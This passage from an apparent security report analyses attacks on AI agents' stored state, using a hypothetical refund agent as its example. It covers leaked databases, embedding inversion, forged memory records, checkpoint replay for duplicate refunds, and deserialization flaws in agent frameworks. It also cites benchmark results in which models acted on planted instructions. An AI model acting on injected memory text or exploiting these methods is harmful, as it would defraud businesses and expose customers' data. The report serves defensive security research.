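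Leaving out names gives limited protection. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* (2025) describes an open database that held more than 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos from two companion apps from one Hong Kong company. The database had no names or email addresses, but it had IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match against other leaks to identify the users. Nobody would need other leaks to identify a customer in the kitchen shop's store, because the name of a rate-limit key includes the customer's email address. The order number in the first message also leads directly to the order result.

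### Customer records and company documents

The order result is the most sensitive part of the kettle session. It gives someone with read access the customer's contact, order and payment details without querying the primary database. A fraudster could phone the customer, mention the cracked kettle and the £62, and ask for the full card number "to complete the refund". The call would be convincing because only the shop should know those details.

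The store is a partial copy of the customer database, covering only people who have contacted the agent and only the fields its tools returned. A `get_order` function that returned the whole customer row, perhaps with a date of birth and years of past orders, would put all of that into the history even if the model needed only the price. The developer who writes the tool therefore helps decide how much a stolen session reveals.

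Customers also hand over documents. *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024) describes an open Google Cloud bucket belonging to WotNot, an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots. The bucket held passports, medical records, CVs and travel itineraries. An agent that extracts text from such a file would usually save it in its history as a tool result.

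Retrieved chunks reveal text from whatever documents the company lets its agent search. Customers can probably read most of the kitchen shop's returns policy on its website, but one of the two saved passages gives the £200 threshold for staff approval. Someone making false claims could use this to keep each claim below £200, so that no person reviews it.

#### Surveys of open vector stores

The vector store from which an agent fetches its chunks holds many more of them than any one session. UpGuard (2025), a security company, surveyed public installations of ChromaDB (also called Chroma), which doesn't require a login by default. In April 2025 it found 1,170 Chroma databases that anyone on the internet could reach. It asked each one for its list of collections, which are separate groups of documents, and then for their contents. The databases gave these results:

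- 406, about a third, returned some data;
- the other two-thirds returned a login error or turned out to be empty.

UpGuard treated the number of collections in a database as a rough sign of how much it was used. It reports that 60% of the databases had more than one collection, 32% had five or more, and the most in any database was 4,315. But most of the 406 databases looked like experiments and contained little unique data. Several held descriptions of flats and hotels for rent in and around India, which a chatbot would give to any visitor who asked.

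A few exposures were more serious. One database contained personal information about members of Canva's creator programme. Another, apparently run by a company that helps online shops with search rankings, held real customer-support chats. The owner seemed to have loaded them so that its chatbot could learn from earlier answers. UpGuard points out that such a chatbot could repeat one customer's details to another, and that a support bot for the AI tool LlamaIndex had leaked personal information in this way.

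Open access to Chroma can include write permission. In a demonstration, UpGuard uploaded misleading documents, deleted correct ones and replaced others with documents that sent users to attacker-controlled resources.

Orca Security looked at Weaviate and Milvus as well as Chroma and found much more sensitive material. The open databases contained national ID numbers, home addresses, patients' diagnoses and photographs, and face-recognition records linked to employee profiles. A visitor could read the original text beside the embeddings. But Orca doesn't say how many databases it examined or how many held such data, and it sells a product that detects exposed vector databases. Its examples show how bad a single case can be, but UpGuard's survey is the better guide to what a typical open database holds.

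Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* counts about 30 open vector databases containing corporate or private data, including a firm's internal emails, financial records, job applicants' CVs, and customers' details and purchases. It doesn't give the number of databases searched, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

None of these surveys covers key-value stores, and the Redis counts don't show how many of the exposed servers hold agent sessions, so that number is still unknown.

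### Credentials that open other systems

An attacker who reads the store can harm people by stealing personal details such as their addresses, and can also use stolen passwords to get into systems that were never exposed. People paste passwords into support conversations, and tools return them when an agent reads a configuration file or an error message. The worker then saves the password like any other text, and LangGraph may copy it into every later checkpoint.

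Orca found an open vector database behind a company's support-ticket system. The tickets contained passwords that customers had sent the support team for help with a technical problem. Orca used them to log in to the customers' accounts on outside platforms. This required no security flaw in those platforms, because the passwords were valid. The customers also had little reason to change their passwords, because the leak was at a different company.

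Log databases also contain credentials. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz found it within minutes. The database ran on ClickHouse, software for analysing large volumes of data, and held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January. The entries included chat histories, API keys (passwords that programs use), directory structures and details of internal services, all in plain text. Wiz had full control of the database but only looked at its contents, and DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

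A log store holds records that software writes for engineers to read. Unlike a session store, it isn't loaded by the agent before its next step, but the same conversation can easily end up in both. If the kitchen shop locks down Redis but logs each full prompt to an open ClickHouse server, an attacker can read the cracked-kettle conversation there.

*Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, from Today's General Counsel, reports that an open server at Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps, held several days of logs. The logs included users' prompts and access tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. An attacker with a working token could have taken over that user's account and read older conversations there, even if they weren't in the leaked logs.

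Software for building agents holds credentials of its own. Legit Security examined 959 public servers running Flowise, a tool for assembling LLM applications with little code. Most had a password, but 438 ran a version with a flaw that let outsiders skip the login. On those servers, Legit found a couple of dozen secrets, including OpenAI API keys, GitHub access tokens and URLs containing database passwords. A GitHub token may give an attacker access to a company's source code, and a database password may give access to its primary database.

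An experiment from 2026 suggests that people who come across such credentials try them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy AWS credentials that alert their owner when someone uses them. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reports evidence of break-ins at AI providers, poor data handling, and unauthorized reading of prompts by companies that run models for online marketplaces. These leaks were on the providers' side, so they don't show how often anyone steals credentials from a customer's own state store.

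### The agent's instructions and tools

A reader of the store can also learn how the agent works. The store may hold the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. Even without the prompt, the saved tool calls in the kettle session show that the agent has a function called `issue_refund`, that the function requires an amount and a payment reference, and that the agent looks up the order and the policy before issuing a refund. If the store also holds a list of tool servers, as Open WebUI's does, the reader learns their addresses, some of which may be inside the company's network.

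This information helps an attacker plan a prompt injection. Knowing the function's name and arguments, the attacker can write a message that asks for exactly the right call, without having to probe the live agent and risk attracting attention. A fraudster could also use a few thousand past sessions to compare the complaints that led to an immediate refund with those that led to a request for photographs, and copy the wording of the successful ones.

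Legit Security found the full configurations and prompts of the applications on the vulnerable Flowise servers, and warns that attackers could use them to exploit weaknesses in the prompts. It didn't test this on the companies' agents. Leaked instructions generally do less damage than a leaked password, because they don't give access to anything by themselves. If the shop can lose money just because a customer knows about the £200 rule, keeping the rule secret won't protect the shop for long.

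### Can embeddings alone reveal the text?

The kitchen shop's store keeps each long-term memory as a sentence beside its embedding, so an attacker doesn't need to decode the embedding. Whether an attacker can decode embeddings matters when the text is missing. For example, a company may choose to store only embeddings with an outside supplier, or may delete a document and leave its embedding behind. It may assume the embeddings are safe because nobody can read a list of numbers.

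That assumption is wrong for short texts, at least under the right conditions. An embedding model gives similar texts similar embeddings, so an attacker can guess a text, compute its embedding and check how close it is to the stolen one. Reconstructing text in this way is called embedding inversion. If *e* is the stolen embedding and *E* the embedding model, the attacker wants the text *x\** that gives the closest match by cosine similarity:

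*x\** = argmax*ₓ* cos(*E*(*x*), *e*)

There are far too many possible sentences to try them all, so the attacker needs a way to make good guesses. Vec2text, a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, uses two fairly small language models:

1. The first model, the inverter, turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
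3. The second model, the corrector, takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and produces a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the match stops improving.

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) recounts two early results. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence. Vec2text at its best recovered 92% of texts exactly, though these were only 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words.

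#### Results on current commercial models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to embedding models that companies use now. They trained an inverter and a corrector for each model on about 8.8 million short web passages. For OpenAI's model, this took about 60 hours on five GPUs. They then tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

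| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (older open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The general prompts, reworded | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health figure is based on prompts from a public collection that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not on patients' records. Many such questions begin the same way, which may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how well their models would guess without the embedding, so part of the success may come from the models' general knowledge of what people ask. The lower scores don't mean that newer embeddings are safer than the ones from 2023, because the texts and settings were different.

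Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original in meaning. A sentence in the shop's long-term memory, such as one about a refund for a cracked kettle, is about as long as these test texts, so an attacker with only its embedding might well learn that a customer got a refund for a broken kettle. It is much less certain that the attacker would also recover the correct order number, since Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure recovery of names or numbers separately.

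#### What the attacker needs

Vec2text requires a separately trained pair of models for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removes that requirement. An ordinary language model proposes the next word, and the method keeps the 30 partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. Once a sentence is complete, the method prompts the model for similar sentences and searches again. Inverting one email's embedding took about 30 seconds on a single GPU.

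Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real emails from Enron. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they found that more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked some information about the original. One email congratulated a colleague on a promotion to managing director, and its garbled reconstruction still contained "promotion" and "MD". The test used only the first 32 tokens of each email and set a low standard by counting any leaked information, but an attacker looking for a secret often needs only the gist.

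Every inversion attack compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) needs either the ability to run the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. Neither is hard to get, since anyone can pay to use OpenAI's embedding model, and a store that keeps text beside even some of its embeddings supplies the pairs. *ALGEN* (2025) notes that earlier methods used between 100,000 and 5 million of these pairs, and presents one that needs only a few. One attack works from a small set of leaked pairs, without access to the embedding model. In a test on OpenAI embeddings, it scored only 0.22 out of 1 for overlap with the original wording, but an older attack that could query the model scored 0.14.

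The attacker usually also needs to know which embedding model produced the vectors. The length of the vectors narrows the choice, and Raelijohn and colleagues show that even someone who can't see the vectors can identify the model. If the system searches a public collection of documents, the attacker sends it a query and notes which documents come back. The attacker then runs the same query over the same collection with each likely model and rules out those that return different documents. Nonsense strings can work well as queries. The method works only if the right model is among those the attacker tries.

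#### Deleted records and scanned pages

Inversion is most worrying when the owner believes the record has been deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) studied HNSW, a common type of vector index that links each embedding to its nearest neighbours. Removing an embedding would break the links, so databases often just mark it as deleted and stop returning it. The researchers deleted 500 of 5,000 records in ChromaDB and then recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. The evidence for Weaviate is indirect. Its files grew after the deletion instead of shrinking.

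Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies. In a stricter test on 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, they recovered at least one name or place from nine records. The attack recovered almost nothing from intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, probably because vec2text had been trained on very different text.

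This attack requires the database's files, for instance from a stolen disk or backup, because the live database no longer returns the deleted embedding. If the kitchen shop kept its memories in ChromaDB and deleted one at a customer's request, the embedding could remain in the index file and in every backup of that file. Chakraborttii and colleagues didn't test Redis.

Some search systems store a scanned page as about a thousand embeddings, one for each small square of the image. Liu and colleagues extended inversion to these embeddings by training an image generator to redraw the page from them. On pages from public document collections, text-recognition software could then read 47% of the original words, and 45% of the numbers, acronyms and capitalized words. The attack needed no information about the pages beyond the stored embeddings. It worked less well on a second system, where it recovered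 fewer words than a baseline that returned the most similar training page.

Storing the embeddings in random order, or merging them in groups, cut word recovery to about 8%. But Liu and colleagues trained another model to restore the order, and in 93.5% of cases the redrawn page was then good enough to pick out the original from 19,252 pages. They found no way to reverse the merging.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding random noise to embeddings protects them. Zhang and colleagues' method still worked with a small amount of noise, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first learns to remove the noise, without seeing a clean embedding. However, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion recovered no meaningful wording from embeddings that were both merged and noisy. That test used an attack without a noise-removal step, so a stronger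 attack might do better.

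## What can write access make the agent do?

An attacker who can write to the kitchen shop's Redis server can move money without breaking into the payment service. The agent already has permission to issue refunds, and whether the model's output calls for one depends partly on the records the worker loads from the store. If the attacker alters a record, the worker passes the altered version to the model, then uses its own valid credentials to carry out whatever action the model outputs.

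The evidence for this comes from laboratory tests, mostly on agents that keep their memory in files or vector stores rather than on live sessions in Redis.

### How stored text reaches the model

The formula that Xie and colleagues use for the model's context shows how much of it such an attacker controls. For step *t* of session *s*, its full form has two parts:

*p*ₛ,ₜ = Access(*P*ₛ,ₜ)

*C*ₛ,ₜ = *A*(*I*, *H*ₛ,ₜ, *p*ₛ,ₜ, *q*ₛ,ₜ)

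| Term | Can someone with write access change it? |
|---|---|
| *C*, the context | Yes, through the terms below |
| *I*, the instructions | Only if the agent loads them from the store |
| *H*, the session history | Yes, if the agent keeps it in the store |
| *P*, all lasting state | Yes, as far as it is in the store |
| Access, the rules for fetching from *P*, such as loading a file every time or searching by similarity | Usually not, but the attacker can write records that a search will find |
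| *p*, the part fetched for this step | Yes, by changing *P* |
| *q*, the current input | Only by posing as the customer, or being one |
| *A*, the assembly procedure | Usually not |

The model receives *C* as one sequence of text. The worker reads each message and its label, such as user, assistant or tool, from the same store, so an attacker can set both. The model can't check who wrote a record or whether it has changed since; only the worker could do that, before it builds the context.

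An edit takes effect the next time a worker loads the record. A worker that loads a session once and then runs several steps from its own memory won't pick up a change made during those steps, and may overwrite it when it saves. An edit is therefore most likely to work between a customer's messages or while the agent waits for staff approval.

### What each kind of change would do to the refund

#### Forged messages

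The simplest change is to add a message. The attacker could insert a fake earlier reply in which the agent confirms that it has checked photographs of the kettle and that a manager has approved a larger payment. The model would then treat this reply as its own.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested forged records of this kind. Their attacker can write to the agent's memory, typically held in a store such as Redis, but can't read it or watch the agent. They planted three records claiming that an earlier system had already validated some data, and labelled them as the agent's own verified reasoning. They then added ten rounds of records that cited the earlier ones as precedent. None of the records told the agent to skip anything.

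The attack made a medical-records agent import patient data without the required checks in all 50 trials with each of three models. The models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old. A trial counted as a success only if the same agent had behaved safely with an empty memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competing evidence, since those two agents could also see search passages or product listings when they decided. The refund agent also sees an order and a policy that might contradict a forged approval.

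#### False tool results and swapped passages

The attacker could edit the stored order result instead of adding a message. If they changed the price from £62 to £190, the model would probably copy the new amount into its call to `issue_refund`, and the refund would still be below the £200 limit for staff approval. The attacker could also replace the payment reference with one from their own purchase, so that the money went to their card. Either change would fail if the refund code looked up the order again in the primary database, or if the payment service refused to refund more than the original payment.

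An attacker can also replace a policy passage, which changes the rule the agent applies rather than the facts of the order. Removing the 30-day limit from the passage saved in one session affects only that customer's refund, but if the attacker removes it in the vector store, the agent may apply the false rule to every customer whose question retrieves the passage. UpGuard replaced documents in an open Chroma database, showing that such a change can require only ordinary write permission.

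#### Fields that steer the program

Some stored values control the code around the model. Suppose the shop's graph has an approval channel, and the worker sends a refund above £200 only when that channel says "approved". An attacker who changes the value to "approved" bypasses the staff check, however well the model resists suspicious text. Changing the checkpoint's record of which nodes have already run might make the framework skip or repeat a step. A false entry in a list of tool servers could make the worker send the customer's details to the attacker's machine. In some formats, altered bytes can run code when the worker loads them.

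#### Deletion

If the attacker deletes the refund result and the final reply, the stored conversation looks as if the shop never paid. When the customer asks what happened to the money, the model may request the refund again. A filter that searches the history for suspicious instructions would find nothing, because the attacker hasn't added any text. The primary database still records the first refund, but that prevents a second one only if the agent or the refund code checks it.

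#### Restoring an older state

An attacker with write access can also force a duplicate refund by making the agent replay from the session's seventh checkpoint. If they deleted the two later checkpoints and the refund tool's saved output, the checkpointer would return the seventh as the latest, and a worker resuming the run would start from there.

*ACRFence* (2026) used simulated outside services, such as a bank, to test what happens when a framework restores a checkpoint after a crash. The agent repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without checkpoints. The simulated bank rejected transfers whose ID it had already seen, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, explains that an agent often generates a slightly different request after a restore, which the outside service treats as new. Only 27 of the 435 works the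 survey covered had any mechanism for rolling an agent back.

Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. *ACRFence* describes an employee who gets a single-use approval token, lets the agent use it, then rewinds the agent to the moment after approval and directs it to use the token for something else. An approval service that keeps its own list of used tokens can reject the second attempt.

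Restoring only part of the state can also leave the agent with records that don't match the rest of it. In one attack in *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent called Hermes removes malicious code from a software project and verifies the result. The user then rolls the files back to the malicious version, but the record of the successful check remains, so the agent can release the malicious code as verified. This attack didn't require changing the contents of any checkpoint. In the shop, a similar mismatch could combine staff approval for one amount with an order result that shows another.

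### How often planted text works

Xie and colleagues measured how often text planted in one session affects a later one. Their benchmark has 486 cases covering online shopping, travel and finance. The attackers have no direct access to the store. They can send the agent messages or supply content that it reads, but the agent itself has to save the text.

Each case uses an agent similar to OpenClaw, with a memory, a file workspace and 14 tools, and has two sessions:

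1. The agent receives the attacker's request and may save something from it.
2. The researchers end the session and discard the conversation, but keep the stored state.
3. In a new session, the agent receives an innocent request from the victim.

The researchers ran every case three times with each of five models. They counted how many attempts led to a write (*N*ᵂ out of *N*), how many of the written texts later entered the model's context (*N*ᴵ), and how many of those achieved the attacker's aim (*N*ᴬ). The end-to-end success rate is the product of the three stages:

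*N*ᴬ/*N* = (*N*ᵂ/*N*) × (*N*ᴵ/*N*ᵂ) × (*N*ᴬ/*N*ᴵ)

In the table, all figures are percentages, and each model's row is an average over the three domains.

| Model | Written | Incorporated, once written | Activated, once incorporated | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.9 | 98.3 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.5 | 88.7 | 78.7 | 47.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.9 | 96.4 | 88.8 | 40.5 |
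| MiniMax-M2.7 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.2 | 71.6 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| Overall average | 77.4 | 86.3 | 64.6 | 41.9 |

The attacks' average end-to-end success rate varied little by domain, at 45.0% for shopping, 40.4% for travel and 40.0% for finance. It varied much more with the attacker's aim. Attempts to make the agent accept a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change what it did with its tools and 6.8% for attempts to change how it chose between options. More than half of the attacks that failed at the last stage did so because the agent kept to its existing decision criteria.

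This suggests that a false price in the order result would be more dangerous to the shop than a stored instruction to pay customers more. The model would have no instruction to refuse, and could reach the wrong amount while processing the order normally. But the benchmark scored facts and actions separately, so it doesn't show how often a false fact leads to a wrong payment.

#### An estimate for direct access

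An attacker who can write to the store doesn't need the agent to save anything. If the other two rates stayed the same, the attack would succeed about 56% of the time (0.863 × 0.646). This is an extrapolation, because Xie and colleagues didn't test direct writes.

The same calculation changes the order of the models. GLM-5.1 was in the middle of the table because it often didn't save the attacker's text, but it was the most likely of the five to act on the text once it was in the store. The estimate for direct access is about 86% for GLM-5.1 and 18% for Llama-3.1-8B.

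The 56% could be too high because the last two rates cover only text that the agent had already agreed to save. Explicit refusals caused 71.3% of the failures to write. A model that refused to save a suspicious instruction might also refuse to follow it if someone else put it in the store. In that case, GLM-5.1's activation rate is high partly because it had already rejected the least convincing attacks.

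The estimate could also be too low, for several reasons. An attacker with direct write access can choose where to put the text. In the benchmark, text stored where the agent always loads it entered the context every time, while text the agent had to search for entered it only about half the time. An edit to the session history would be loaded every time, which alone would raise the estimate to 64.6%. The attacker can also imitate a tool result exactly, try again after a failure, or change a field that the model never sees.

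Direct write access also makes subtle changes easier. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), planted commands succeeded 67.89% of the time on OpenClaw, but unobtrusive facts consistent with the agent's policy succeeded only 8.33% of the time, largely because the agent had little reason to save them. Someone who can write to the store can save such facts without the agent's help.

Other studies give similar figures for the last stage. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that, on average, 60% of attacks activated across the agents and models it tested. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes planting false memories about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of the tests in which they retrieved the false memory, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

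### Tampering with OpenClaw and its variants

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw and two systems based on it. NemoClaw runs the agent's tools under a separate user account, and SeClaw adds several security features. Sixty of the 406 tasks concern persistent state:

- 20 plant an instruction in the agent's memory through an email, document or other content that the user asks it to process;
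- 10 use memory files that an add-on or some earlier tampering has edited directly;
- 20 begin with a legitimate request to save findings, which can put passwords into memory;
- 10 change the agent's settings, for instance so that it runs commands without asking the user.

The table shows the percentage of these 60 tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
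| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3 | 80.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 | 40.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 31.7 |

The ten direct edits most closely match an attacker with write access to a state store, but these totals combine them with 50 other tasks, including 20 about saved passwords that measure leaks and involve no false information. The results are therefore better evidence that both the model and the surrounding software matter than they are of how often a direct edit would work.

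SeClaw more than halved the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 but tripled it for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of its advantage comes from having fewer features, since six of the ten attacks on settings target options it doesn't have. SeClaw's memory audit and snapshots, which are meant to protect the integrity of stored memories, reduced the success rate of attacks on memory by only about one percentage point on average.

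Niu and colleagues' settings tasks also show why a careful model isn't enough. Once someone turns off the rule that makes the agent ask before running a command, every later session starts without it, and the model may have no sign that the rule ever existed.

### Earlier attacks with and without write access

Researchers had studied both kinds of attacker before these benchmarks. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add records to an agent's memory or document collection. Each planted record pairs a query containing a trigger phrase with an example of the harmful action. When a later query contains the same phrase, the agent retrieves the planted records and the model imitates the example.

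The attack finds a suitable phrase *x* by minimizing *L*ᵤₙᵢ(*x*) + *λL*꜀ₚₜ(*x*). The first term decreases as queries containing the phrase move further from ordinary queries in the embedding space, the second decreases as they move closer to one another, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The planted records therefore occupy a region of the space that contains almost nothing else, so ordinary queries rarely retrieve them. The attack also requires that the phrase produce the harmful action and read naturally.

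In driving, question-answering and medical-records agents, the search retrieved planted records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and normal performance fell by less than 1%, so routine testing might not reveal the attack. The attack requires a query that contains the trigger, but in the kitchen shop the attacker could pose as a customer and type it.

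*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no write access. The attacker only sends ordinary queries to an agent that stores past queries and reasoning in a memory shared by all users. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation that this patient's data is now under another patient's ID. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning and saves it. The attacker then sends shorter and shorter versions until the agent produces the false reasoning in response to a normal-looking query. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent finds these saved examples and may retrieve the wrong patient's prescription.

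MINJA got its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended false reasoning in 76.8%, on agents using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its success rate is higher than AgentPoison's, but the two can't be compared directly because the studies used different tasks and definitions of success. An attacker with write access could plant the finished records at once, without MINJA's series of queries, and could do so even if each user had a separate memory.

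### Do newer models resist planted text better?

Newer models resist some attacks better, but they aren't consistently safer. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to direct write access. It put harmful instructions straight into the memory and instruction files of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, in ten trials for each combination.

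| What the planted text asked for | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes a private login key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install a package with known flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Average of the three | 63.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed the instruction to expose the key, which was the most obviously malicious request. Both usually installed the flawed package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable overall than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's score for the package is misleading because the model treated the instruction as legitimate and just didn't run the installation. In one case, it copied the instruction into a more trusted file.

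The credit-card results also show that the low rate for preferences in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues doesn't apply to every model or setting. GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time, even though another file in the workspace contained an instruction to stay neutral between brands.

A model can refuse an instruction and still leave it in place for the next session. In tests with two rounds of the same attack, Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. When it recognized the credit-card rule as an attack, it usually warned the user and asked whether to delete the rule. If the user ignores the warning and later switches to a weaker model, that model will read the same file. A successful attack can also make the next one easier. Haiku 4.5 added the key-exposing code in 60% of first rounds and 100% of second rounds, apparently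 because it found the code in a file it had written earlier.

The latest evidence comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), which tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the agent's first task, then tracked the effects in later tasks. As in Xie and colleagues, the attacker couldn't write to the memory directly.

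When plain malicious text came back from memory, GPT-5.6-Luna acted on it in 14–24% of tasks, depending on the memory system. The activation rate in the earlier benchmark was much higher, at 64.6%, but that benchmark used different tasks and attacks. After Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve the text over several rounds of trial runs, the rate rose to 29–64%. The attack succeeded at least once in 30% of task sequences with the memory system Graphiti and in 71% with A-MEM. Attacks written for GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on three other recent models.

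The memory system made such a large difference partly because of what it retrieves. In one case, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relationships, which left the text out. All five systems could also spread the text by saving a record of the agent acting on it, so that a later search could return both the original and the new record. Yang and colleagues suggest that this repetition may make the instruction look like an established practice, much as the forged precedents did in the medical-records test.

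Filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations beforehand made the attack much weaker. The share of later tasks affected fell to about 5% or less with every system, and to zero with Letta. This was mainly because the search could return many other records instead of the malicious text. An attacker who can edit the current session's history avoids this problem, because the worker loads that history without searching for it.

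## How can a stored record run code on the agent's server?

If an agent worker deserializes records unsafely, an attacker can plant one that runs code as soon as the worker loads it. In several agent frameworks, the stored bytes could determine which function the worker called while rebuilding the stored objects. This attack works without the model, whereas most changes to a stored conversation do harm only if the model acts on them.

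RediShell and similar flaws give an attacker control of the Redis server. Control of the worker can be more useful to the attacker, because the worker has to log in to everything the agent uses. In the kitchen shop, that includes the payment service and the primary database.

The evidence comes from software advisories and security companies' research, not from attacks on real agents.

### Why a framework stores more than text

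A Python program handling a refund might keep the price as a `Decimal`, a number type that avoids rounding errors, and the delivery date as a date object, so that it can count the days since delivery and apply the 30-day limit. JSON, a common text format for data, has no date type. If the worker saved the delivery date as plain JSON, it would get back text that it couldn't subtract from today's date.

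LangGraph deals with this through a serializer, a component that turns objects into bytes and back. It handles dates, LangGraph's own data types and many others, according to LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026). When the storage format has no equivalent for a type, the serializer can store directions for rebuilding the object. In the simplest case, these are a module *m* (a file of Python code), a name *n* in that module, and an argument *a*. To load the object, the worker imports the module, looks up the name and makes this call:

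value = *m.n*(*a*)

For the kettle's price, *m* would be `decimal`, *n* would be `Decimal` and *a* would be "62.00". Python creates an object by calling its class as it would a function, so this step also works if *n* names an ordinary function. An attacker who can change the three values can name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the command to run. The worker runs the command while loading the record, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards cannot prevent the attack.

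Agent frameworks have allowed this in three storage formats:

- A pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and they can include importing a function and calling it.
- MessagePack, or msgpack, is a compact binary format that normally holds only data. It lets developers add extension types, and LangGraph used one to store the module, name and argument.
- JSON can't call anything by itself, but a framework can add a "reviver", code that looks for objects with certain marker fields and rebuilds them. LangGraph's reviver read the function's name and arguments from the object.

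### AutoGPT

AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, pickled values into a Redis cache and later unpickled whatever bytes Redis returned, without checking a signature to confirm that AutoGPT had written them. An attacker who could replace a shared cache entry could therefore run commands in AutoGPT's backend container (OSV, *CVE-2026-33233*, 2026). The commands would run when the backend next read the entry.

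The flaw affected versions 0.6.34 to 0.6.51 and was fixed in 0.6.52. AutoGPT's *Refreshed marketplace, usage monitor, and personalized prompts* (2026) dates that version to the week of 13–20 March, two months before the public record of the flaw appeared.

Other software that pickles values into Redis has the same weakness. The documentation for Endocore, a Python framework with an optional Redis cache, warns that anything that can write a cache key can run code when that key is next read.

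### Four flaws in how LangGraph loads data

LangChain disclosed four such flaws in LangGraph between November 2025 and June 2026. The version numbers in the table are for `langgraph-checkpoint`, the library that contains the serializer, unless the table names another package.

| Flaw | Format | What had to be true | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 (November 2025) | JSON | The application saved untrusted data, and the serializer fell back to JSON | 3.0.0 limits what JSON records can name and removes the fallback |
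| CVE-2026-27794 (February 2026) | Pickle | The application used LangGraph's cache, and the attacker could write to it | 4.0.0 turns off pickle by default |
| CVE-2026-28277 (March 2026) | Msgpack | The attacker could change stored checkpoints | `langgraph` 1.0.10 adds an optional list of permitted types |
| CVE-2026-48775 (June 2026) | JSON | The attacker could change stored checkpoints | 4.1.1 narrows what the reviver can rebuild |

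#### CVE-2025-64439

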